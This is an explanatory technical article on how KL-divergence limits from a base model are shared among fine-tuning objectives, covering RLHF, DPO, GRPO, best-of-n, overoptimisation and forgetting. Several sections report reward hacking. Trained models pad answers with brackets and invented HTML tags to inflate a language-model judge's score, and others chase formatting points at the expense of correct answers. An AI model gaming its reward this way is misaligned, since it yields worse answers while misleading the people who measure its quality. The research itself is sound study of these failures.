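# How competing fine-tuning objectives share a limited distance from the base model

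## Fine-tuning and how distance from the base model is measured

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a particular use. Developers who turn a text predictor into an assistant usually want several things at once: useful answers, no help with causing harm, truthfulness and a suitable writing style. Training for each objective changes the probabilities the model assigns to its possible responses, which moves it away from the base model, the model it started from. Developers limit the total distance because a model that moves far tends to exploit flaws in the scores that guide its training and to lose abilities it had before. The objectives therefore share this limited distance, and how they share it depends on how the distance is measured and from which starting model.

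### From text predictor to assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model has learned a lot from this text but has no tendency to be helpful. It may answer a question, or it may continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

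Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on prompts paired with good responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, and many later assistants follow some version of its recipe. The researchers first fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 in this way, on demonstrations that about 40 contractors supplied for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. This network takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses scored well. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from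 human feedback, or RLHF.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, which is the quality people want. Fine-tuning on the proxy can therefore lead to overoptimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

Two algorithms for the reinforcement learning step come up repeatedly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, samples responses from the model and raises the probability of those that score above a learned estimate of the expected score, keeping each update small. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the learned estimate and compares each response with a group of the model's other responses to the same prompt.

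A third method does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train directly on pairs of responses to a prompt x, one that people preferred (y_w) and one that they rejected (y_l). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

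where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and π is the model in training. The other model, π_ref, is the reference model, a frozen model against which training measures movement. The loss falls as π comes to favour the preferred response over the rejected one more strongly than π_ref does. Rafailov and colleagues derive this loss from the objective that RLHF maximises, so the coefficient β governs the distance from the reference model in both methods.

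Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are three training objectives that Ouyang and colleagues adopted from earlier work by Askell and others. A helpful model gets the user's task done, such as finding the bug in a pasted function. An honest model, asked who won an obscure regional chess tournament, replies that it does not know instead of inventing a name. A harmless model declines to write a message that tricks a pensioner into revealing a bank password. Style is a fourth objective and covers tone, length and layout, such as answering a short question in two plain sentences instead of a page of bullet points.

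These goals can conflict on a single prompt, most obviously when a user asks for something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in training, then asked labellers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. They left a better way of resolving the conflict to future work.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π0 for the base model, π for the fine-tuned model, x for a prompt and y for a complete response. Then

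KL(π ‖ π0) = E over y∼π of log [ π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ]

The KL is the average logarithm of how many times more likely a response is under the fine-tuned model than under the base model, with responses drawn from the fine-tuned model. In practice, one also averages over a set of prompts. Two identical models have a KL of zero, and the true value is never negative. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At one nat, the fine-tuned model's responses are, on geometric average, about 2.72 times more likely under it than under the base model.

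Suppose the base model gives a certain response to a prompt 10% of the time. Fine-tuning raises this to 90%, and all other responses keep their proportions to one another. The favoured response has become nine times likelier and every other response nine times less likely, so

KL = 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76 nats

If fine-tuning also reshuffled the other responses among themselves, the cost would be higher.

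The order of the two models matters, although this example gives 1.76 either way. RLHF penalties average over the fine-tuned model's own responses, so the penalty is large when that model often says things the base model would hardly ever say. Raising a response from 1% to 50% gives a KL divergence of 1.61 nats with the fine-tuned model first and 0.64 with the base model first. Eliminating a response that the base model gave 10% of the time gives only 0.11 nats with the fine-tuned model first, but an infinite divergence with the base model first. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "KL distance" is a loose expression, partly because a true distance would be the same in both directions. The order also varies between papers, so it needs checking. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues put the base model first in an experiment on forgetting that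 Lambert describes.

### From whole responses to tokens

A model produces a response one token at a time, and the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum. Writing y<t for the tokens before position t, this gives

KL(π ‖ π0) = E over y∼π of Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y<t) ‖ π0(·|x, y<t) )

To measure the divergence, we compare the two models' next-token probabilities at each position, given the same preceding text, then add up the results and average over responses that the fine-tuned model writes. A 300-token response with an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token has a total of 3 nats. Both numbers can describe the same model, so a figure is hard to interpret unless it is labelled as per token or per response.

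Practitioners cannot compute the full expectation exactly, because a language model can produce infinitely many strings, so they sample responses and average the log-ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, show that this estimate can be noisy enough to come out negative, although the true divergence is never negative. They instead compute the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled response and sum the results, whereas the simpler method uses only the sampled token at each position. Their method adds no computational overhead, because the model has already calculated those probabilities, and its variance is never larger than the simpler method's. They tested it on GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive film reviews and got markedly steadier estimates.

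The effect of the KL estimate also depends on where it enters training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Putting the same log-ratio in the loss contributes a gradient that averages zero, so the run behaves as if it had no KL penalty. The original GRPO adds a per-token penalty to the loss, often with a different estimator, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes. That penalty does restrain the model, but its gradient is biased. Two runs with the same nominal coefficient may therefore be constrained quite differently, so the KL measured afterwards is a better guide than the configured coefficient.

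### A price or a budget

There are two standard ways to write the limit into the training objective. The penalised form charges for distance:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π0)

Here r is the reward and β, the penalty coefficient, is the price in reward of each nat. (Some papers write λ or τ.) The constrained form sets a ceiling:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to KL(π ‖ π0) ≤ K

K is the divergence budget, the largest KL that training may use.

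The two forms have the same set of solutions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the constrained problem is convex and the base model strictly satisfies the constraint, so a standard duality result makes β the multiplier attached to the budget. Sweeping β from high to low gives the best achievable reward at every K. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the solution for a given budget is unique. This solution is the base model with each response's probability reweighted by an exponential of its reward.

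In a numerical example of the correspondence, the 10% response scores exactly one point more than each alternative.

| β | Probability of the favoured response | KL used (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| about 0.23 | 90% | 1.76 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 100% | approaching 2.30 |

Raising the budget above 2.30 nats doesn't increase the reward in this example, because the model already gives the best response every time. So "every K" means every K up to the point where the reward reaches its maximum.

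Yang and colleagues impose the ceiling on each prompt separately, whereas ordinary training uses one β for all prompts. A single β sets an average budget across prompts, and those with more reward to gain will use more than an equal share. The equivalence also applies to exact optima, which real training runs may not reach.

PPO also has a built-in restraint that is easy to confuse with either form. It discourages large steps away from a recent version of the model, so it limits how fast the model moves and only indirectly affects the total distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set β to zero in most of their reinforcement learning experiments and still tracked how the KL from the initial model grew.

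### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling involves no further training. One draws n responses from the base model, scores them all with the reward model and returns the highest scorer. The responses that come out nevertheless follow a new distribution, and its divergence from the base model has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If the base model's responses are ranked by reward, a response's rank u is the fraction of responses that score below it. Picking the best of n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n·u^(n−1). The formula is the average of the logarithm of that factor over the selected responses. It doesn't depend on what the reward measures, so for the same n, selecting for harmlessness produces the same distance from the base model as selecting for brevity.

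The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so distance grows slowly as n increases. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula keeps growing without limit, but the true KL cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that n draws will rarely contain a repeat, which is plausible for a long essay but doubtful for a yes-or-no question.

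The reward gained per nat of KL also depends on the method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. This is partly because a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL without increasing the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later calculated the highest reward possible at each KL for a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to that maximum, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short.

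### Which distance, and from which model

KL divergence compares two models' outputs. Another way to measure distance is to compare their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, for instance by taking the straight-line distance between the two lists. The two measures can give very different results. Swapping two neurons inside a network, together with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output unchanged, while a small change to sensitive weights can alter the outputs a lot. Weight distance is also a single number for the whole model, whereas KL depends on the prompts, so a model may stay close to its base on the training prompts and differ widely on others. "Divergence" and "distance from the base model" here mean KL on outputs unless the text specifies weights.

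The starting point can also cause confusion. "Base model" often means the pretrained model, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term for a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues apply their penalty from the supervised model, so their KL excludes the changes that training on demonstrations had already made to GPT-3. According to Lambert, the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model (one that supervised fine-tuning has taught to follow instructions) and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Moving the reference to a later checkpoint resets the measured distance to zero, however much the model has already changed.

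The choice of reference model can change the measured distance by a factor of ten. Suppose a pretrained model refuses a prompt 1% of the time, the instruction-tuned model 50% and the final model 90%, with all other responses keeping their relative proportions. The final model is then 0.37 nats from the instruction-tuned model but 3.82 nats from the pretrained model. The distances for the two training stages, 1.61 and 0.37 nats, sum to only 1.98, so adding them does not give the distance from the pretrained model. Under a limit of one nat, the final model is within the limit if distance is measured from the instruction-tuned model and over it if measured from the pretrained model.

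## Why the distance is limited, and when the limit does not bind

Developers limit the distance from the base model because a model that moves far may exploit flaws in the reward or lose earlier abilities. If both dangers are real, an objective that uses up distance leaves less for the others. Developers can drop the limit in kinds of training where neither danger arises, and several recent recipes omit it.

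### How far a proxy reward can be trusted

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement in 2022. Human labels cost too much to collect at every point of a training run, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score for the responses.

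The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score well. Write d for the square root of the KL from the initial model, and a and b for constants fitted to each proxy:

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the best stopping point would be 6.25 nats, and a model pushed to 25 nats would be no better than the one it started from. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats.

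Larger proxies had a smaller b, so more optimisation was possible before quality declined. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, which suggests that the limit came from the reward model rather than the model being trained. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses drifting outside the range of the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

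The same paper introduced the idea of KL as "a resource to be spent". Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data helped, but the researchers found no clean law for how the useful amount of KL depends on the quantity of preference data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and any given prompt makes a fraction p of those responses relevant. A developer has M pairwise comparisons and a divergence budget of K. The average gain in true reward is then at most

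σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The minimum has one term for distance and one for data. Moving K nats away from a policy independent of the rewards can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the developer has no information about any others. The best possible policy therefore picks the highest-reward response from the roughly 2pM that are both known and relevant, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows no faster than σ√(2 log N). Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound.

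Their practical advice is to increase K in line with log(pM). A smaller K gives up available reward, while a larger one lets the model move further from the base than the comparisons can guide it. More comparisons therefore increase the useful distance, but slowly. Doubling their number adds about 0.7 nats, and multiplying it by 500 adds about 6.2.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, raising M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. For the larger proxies, √(log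 M) fit better by a small but statistically significant margin.

These experiments used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses rather than training a policy. The bound also levels off beyond log(pM), so it explains why extra distance stops helping but not why it starts to hurt. Extra distance hurts only if the proxy is systematically wrong about the responses that optimisation favours.

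### When a small distance gives no protection

A limit on divergence from the base model is useful only if staying close to that model keeps the damage small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

Suppose the chance that a base-model response scores above t is 1/t². Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. Raising their frequency to one in a hundred adds at least about 10 points to the average reward, with a KL of 0.08 nats. Scores above a million occur once in a trillion responses. Raising their frequency to one in 100,000 also adds at least about 10 points, but with a KL of only 0.00015 nats. A policy that goes further into the tail can reach any average proxy reward with a KL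 arbitrarily close to zero. If those scores are errors, the model is no better than before, because nearly all its responses are unchanged.

Light-tailed rewards do not allow this, because a limited KL then limits the gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is also independent of true quality, loosening the penalty keeps improving the true reward. They examined two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed on most tests. They also searched for strings that one of the models would overrate, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would have added 13 nats of KL and less than 0.03 points of reward. The catastrophic case is therefore proven to be possible, but nobody has yet observed it in these models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the ordinary decline Gao and colleagues measured occurs because the errors are not independent of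 true quality, since what earns undeserved reward also tends to make a response worse.

A small distance can also hide a large change because KL is averaged over prompts. A model that changes completely on one prompt in 10,000, moving 10 nats on that prompt, has moved only 0.001 nats on average. Gao and colleagues noted that very small, well-aimed changes could alter behaviour substantially while using little KL. Conversely, a large distance can be harmless when it comes from drift unrelated to the reward. Such drift partly explains why reinforcement learning used more KL than best-of-n. Another reason is that each update starts from the previous policy. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

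They also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL. The penalty made training settle earlier, with much the same effect as stopping the run early. They warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings, and later experiments with other models show a benefit from the penalty.

### What movement costs in old abilities

The second reason to limit distance is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. They then tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following. At similar scores on the new task, the supervised models had lost much more performance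 on these benchmarks. The GRPO models' benchmark performance barely changed, even though they were trained without a KL penalty.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied what predicts forgetting on a problem small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits, where any label of the right parity (odd or even) counted as correct. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. The KL divergence on the digit task, with the base model first, predicted the drop in clothing accuracy with an R² of 0.96. With the fine-tuned model first, the R² was 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58.

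The headline R² of 0.96 comes from this toy network. In the language model experiments, R² was 0.71, and the researchers attribute the lower value to noisier measurements.

In a more direct test, they calculated which of the many equally correct labellings of the digits was closest to the base model and used it for supervised training. The network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning protects old abilities because it tends to find solutions close to the base model. It trains on-policy, meaning on responses the current model generates, so it mostly reweights what the model already does.

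When a reward depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong, the nearest perfect solution keeps the base model's correct responses in their original proportions and removes the rest. Its distance from the base model is −ln(s) nats, where s is the base model's success rate. That distance is 1.39 nats for a prompt the base model answers correctly a quarter of the time, and 4.61 nats for one it answers correctly 1% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training reaches this solution under idealised conditions that neural networks do not generally satisfy.

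*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. But distance was a much weaker guide to how much these models forgot. Across the runs with reported KL, the correlation between KL and the loss on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation (R² ≈ 0.27).

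Some of their individual results are hard to reconcile with a fixed amount of forgetting per nat of KL. GRPO training on an arithmetic puzzle moved a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by a KL of 70.6, and its average score on other tasks did not fall. Supervised training on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's own correct answers to general-knowledge questions moved it by only 3.0, but its score on other tasks fell by 14 percentage points. Part of the variation may come from pooling different models and tasks, since KL accumulates over more tokens in long responses. But even on a single task, the supervised run with the larger KL sometimes caused less forgetting.

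Chen and colleagues then removed the KL penalty from GRPO. Forgetting stayed about the same in every case except Llama models trained to follow formatting instructions. It depended instead on where the training responses came from. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model wrote a new set of training responses at the start of each pass through the data. A developer worried about old abilities may therefore gain more from changing the source of the training data than from tightening the divergence budget. In a simplified simulation, however, on-policy training also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

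### Recipes that drop the penalty

Reasoning models are the clearest cases of training without a penalty for distance from the base model. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open recipe for training a pretrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. The recipe omits the KL penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, with an extra penalty for excessive length. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from near zero to 50%.

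Teams have continued to train without the KL penalty. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) reports reasoning runs, again with a program checking the final answer against the correct one, that switch off the penalty in both places it can enter, the reward and the loss. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) list the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among those who dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training.

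Ackermann and colleagues also compared training with and without the penalty under three kinds of reward. The first was a rule that checks the final answer and its format. The second was a score from 1 to 5 given by a language model that saw the correct answer. The third was a reward model trained on preferences. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems for the first two and the win rate against reference responses for the third.

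| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Trained reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
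| Trained reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The penalty was useless or harmful when the rule supplied the reward, but when the judge supplied it, removing the penalty left the larger model far worse than before training. Models filled their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the judge's score. This was not the unbounded failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, because the judge's scores could not exceed 5. A cap on the reward rules out that failure, but a model can still raise its score without giving better answers.

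The results for trained reward models also complicate the comparison between a KL penalty and early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped all these runs early, based on win rate during training, and the penalised models still performed better.

The last column shows results for gradient regularisation, which sets no limit on distance. It penalises the size of the reward gradient, which steers training towards solutions where small changes to the weights make little difference to the reward. The rationale is that exploits, such as a particular arrangement of brackets that fools a judge, tend to be sharp peaks in the reward. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in every row, so limiting distance was not the best guard against a flawed reward in these experiments. However, the models were small, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a broad region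 where the reward is wrong.

Rule-based rewards can also be hacked. In the unregularised runs, the 0.5B model gained easy formatting points at the expense of correct answers. On a harder mathematics benchmark, a 1.5B model stayed roughly level or improved on the easiest questions after the first 250 steps but got worse on the hardest. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Lambert and colleagues that found reward hacking when a program checked whether responses obeyed stated constraints and the KL penalty was low. Even a perfect check of such constraints doesn't measure most of what makes a response good.

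### Resetting the reference model

Another approach keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference model. Liu and colleagues introduced this for long reasoning runs in their 2025 ProRL recipe. When the reward stagnated, they replaced the reference model with the current model and continued training. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the aim was to stop the KL term from dominating the reward.

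The exponential reweighting described earlier determines how repeated rounds of training affect the total distance. One round of fully optimised training multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), apart from normalisation. A second round, starting from the result, multiplies it by exp(r/β) again. After i rounds, the policy is the same as if it had been trained for a single round with penalty coefficient β/i.

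In the earlier example, the base model gives the best response 10% of the time, and that response scores one point more than the others. With β = 1, one round raises this to 23%. Five rounds raise it to 94%, at a total distance of 1.96 nats from the base model. But no single round moves the model more than 0.12 nats from that round's reference, so a developer who looked only at the reported KL would think the run was tightly constrained throughout.

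Resets can do more than this, since lowering β does not always work as well. Ackermann and colleagues tried both on a summarisation task with a trained reward model. In three of four setups, resets beat a fixed reference by 8 to 16 percentage points in win rate, and in the fourth they made almost no difference. They tried a range of β values on one model, and none matched the resets. They attribute the difference to the long stretch of training before each reset, during which the model settles into a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate. On a broader set of instructions, resets were slightly better than an ordinary penalty for one model size and slightly worse for two.

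### What restrains a model without a penalty

Even without a KL term, other parts of training limit how far the model moves. *DAPO* keeps PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to lower a token's probability by more than 20%, or raise it by more than 28%, relative to the model that generated the current batch. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise to about 1.28% in one batch. Because the limit is reset with each batch, the token would pass 50% after 16 batches at that rate. The low learning rate, one millionth in both *DAPO* and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, also slows movement, and the total distance depends on how long training runs.

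The reward can also stop producing a gradient. When all the responses to a prompt are correct, they receive the same reward, so GRPO gets no gradient from that prompt. *DAPO* filters out such prompts, along with those where every response is wrong, and fills the batch with others. A trained reward model, by contrast, seldom gives a group of different responses exactly the same score, so the gradient keeps pushing the model after the useful improvements are over.

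### An imposed limit with a statistical reason

Developers set the limit on distance, whether through K or β, and can change it or leave it out. The best reason to set one is statistical, because a reward learned from a finite set of judgements supports only a limited amount of optimisation. That amount grows with better reward models and, slowly, with more data. This reason mostly disappears when a program can check everything the developer wants.

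There is little sign of a physical limit, meaning a fixed number of nats that a network can absorb. Chen and colleagues measured a KL above 800 in some supervised runs. Those models lost old abilities, but the forgetting depended heavily on how they had moved. Shenfeld and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why larger shifts disrupt earlier knowledge. They list limited capacity as a possible explanation, which would be the closest thing to a physical limit if it proved correct.

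When a model has several objectives, their rewards may therefore need different limits. Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 3,000 for harmlessness. If the two datasets are otherwise alike, the rule from Aouad and colleagues would allow about 4.6 nats more for helpfulness than for harmlessness. A mathematics reward with an exact checker might need no limit at all. But ordinary training applies a single β to the whole model, so a penalty strict enough to protect the weakest reward also discourages movement that would have been safe for the others.

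## How a fixed divergence is divided between objectives

Training with a single β limits the model's total divergence from the base model but doesn't set how much of it goes to each objective. Each objective's share depends on how widely its reward varies across the base model's responses and on how that reward varies with the others. Both dependencies follow from the solution for a single reward.

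### The tilted policy

The optimum of KL-penalised training is the exponential reweighting of the base model introduced earlier. In full, for a given prompt, it is

π_β(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

This is the tilted policy. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.5, if one response scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e², or about 7.4, times what it was under the base model.

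Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. Substituting the tilted policy into the training objective shows that every policy q satisfies

E_q[r] − β KL(q ‖ π0) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π_β)

The term β log Z is the same for every q, and the last KL is zero only when q is the tilted policy. Training with a KL penalty therefore moves the model towards one fixed target, the tilted policy. A model that doesn't reach this target scores below the maximum by β times the last KL, measured in nats.

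*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, the tilted policy is the base model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

Fine-tuning usually combines several objectives by taking a weighted sum of their rewards. The exponential of a sum is a product, so each objective multiplies a response's probability by its own factor. With exact optimisation, training for helpfulness and then for harmlessness gives the same policy as training for both at once, provided that the second stage uses the result of the first as both its starting point and its reference model.

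### How much reward a distance can buy

Taking the logarithm of the tilted policy gives r = β log(π_β/π0) + β log Z. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average this over the tilted policy's responses, then over the base model's, and subtract:

gain in average reward = β [ KL(π_β ‖ π0) + KL(π0 ‖ π_β) ]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL in both directions. In the earlier example, the base model gives the best response 10% of the time, and β = 1 raises this to 23%. The average reward rises by 0.132 points. The KL is 0.073 nats with the tilted policy first and 0.059 with the base model first, which also add up to 0.132.

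This identity requires the trained model, so it can't predict the gain in advance. A second formula needs only the base model's responses. For any reward r′, whether or not training used it,

gain in r′ = Cov( r′, exp(r/β)/Z )

with the covariance over the base model's responses. An objective rises if the responses that training favours tend to score well on it, and falls if they tend to score badly.

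The result is especially simple when the reward r follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting moves the whole bell curve up by σ²/β without changing its shape, at a cost of K = σ²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β gives

gain = σ√(2K)

A divergence of 8 nats therefore allows a gain of 4 standard deviations. The first standard deviation takes 0.5 nats and the fourth takes 3.5.

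Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the same expression, σ√(2K), is an upper limit on the gain whenever the reward has sub-Gaussian tails, meaning tails no heavier than those of some normal distribution. Here σ describes the tails and can be larger than the standard deviation. This limit is also the distance half of the earlier law from Aouad and colleagues. They derive it from a standard inequality, by which the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

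### How close training comes to the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the limit for two tasks. The safety task used a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The summarisation task used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and Reddit posts. For each prompt, they drew 10,000 responses from the base model, scored them, and calculated the highest possible gain at each KL. They compared this limit with best-of-n, for n up to 10,000, and with models they trained by PPO, GRPO and DPO under many settings.

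The table gives the largest gain each method reached within the range of KL that the estimate covered.

| Method | Safety (up to 9.14 nats) | Summarisation (up to 7.96 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO | 2.084 (75%) | 0.214 (55%) |
| DPO | 1.690 (61%) | 0.218 (56%) |

Some of the agreement between best-of-n and the limit is built into the method. An estimate from 10,000 samples cannot reach a KL above ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats. Near that ceiling, the estimate reduces to the score of the best sample, which is also what best-of-10,000 returns. The agreement at smaller distances is better evidence, because 1,000 samples give almost the same curve there as 10,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds some theoretical support by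 citing proofs that best-of-n approaches the optimum, although those proofs assume bounded rewards and further regularity conditions.

The trained models fall far short of the limit, by an amount that varies with the settings. Across 18 combinations of settings, DPO's best gain on the safety task ranged from 0.51 to 1.69. GRPO reached a higher peak reward than PPO on both tasks, but PPO had the larger area under its reward-KL curve, so neither was clearly better. Best-of-n needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt to approach the limit at the largest distances, which makes it impractical as a substitute.

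### Dividing the distance between several rewards

Monteiro Paes and colleagues do not study several objectives competing for one budget, but their covariance formula leads to a simple model of it. Assume that the rewards are jointly normal over the base model's responses to a prompt. Let Σ be their covariance matrix and w the list of weights. The combined reward then has variance wᵀΣw, and its covariance with reward i is (Σw)ᵢ, the i-th entry of Σw. Tilting by the combined reward costs

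K = wᵀΣw / (2β²)

and raises objective i by (Σw)ᵢ/β. Eliminating β gives

gain of objective i = √(2K) · (Σw)ᵢ / √(wᵀΣw)

The fraction equals the objective's standard deviation multiplied by its correlation with the combined reward. Each objective therefore gains what it would gain if it were optimized alone at the same divergence, multiplied by that correlation.

The next table shows the formula's results at K = 8 nats. The trained objectives have equal weights, and all objectives have equal spreads unless otherwise noted.

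| Objectives | Gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One alone | 4 |
| Two, independent | 2.83 each |
| Ten, independent | 1.26 each |
| Two, correlation −0.5 | 2 each |
| Two, correlation +0.5 | 3.46 each |
| Two, independent, with spreads of 2 and 1 | 3.58 and 1.79 |
| One trained and one untrained, correlation −0.5 | 4 and −2 |

When two independent objectives split a divergence of 8 nats equally, each gains √(2 × 4) = 2.83 standard deviations, which is 71% of the 4 it would have gained alone. Each keeps more than half because every additional nat adds less gain than the one before. With ten objectives, each uses 0.8 nats and gains 1.26 standard deviations. Raising all ten to 4 standard deviations would take 80 nats.

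The loss from sharing the divergence is similar in size to the loss from imperfect training. GRPO reached 77% of the limit on the safety task with only one reward to optimise. A developer with two independent objectives might therefore recover about as much by improving the algorithm as by removing one objective.

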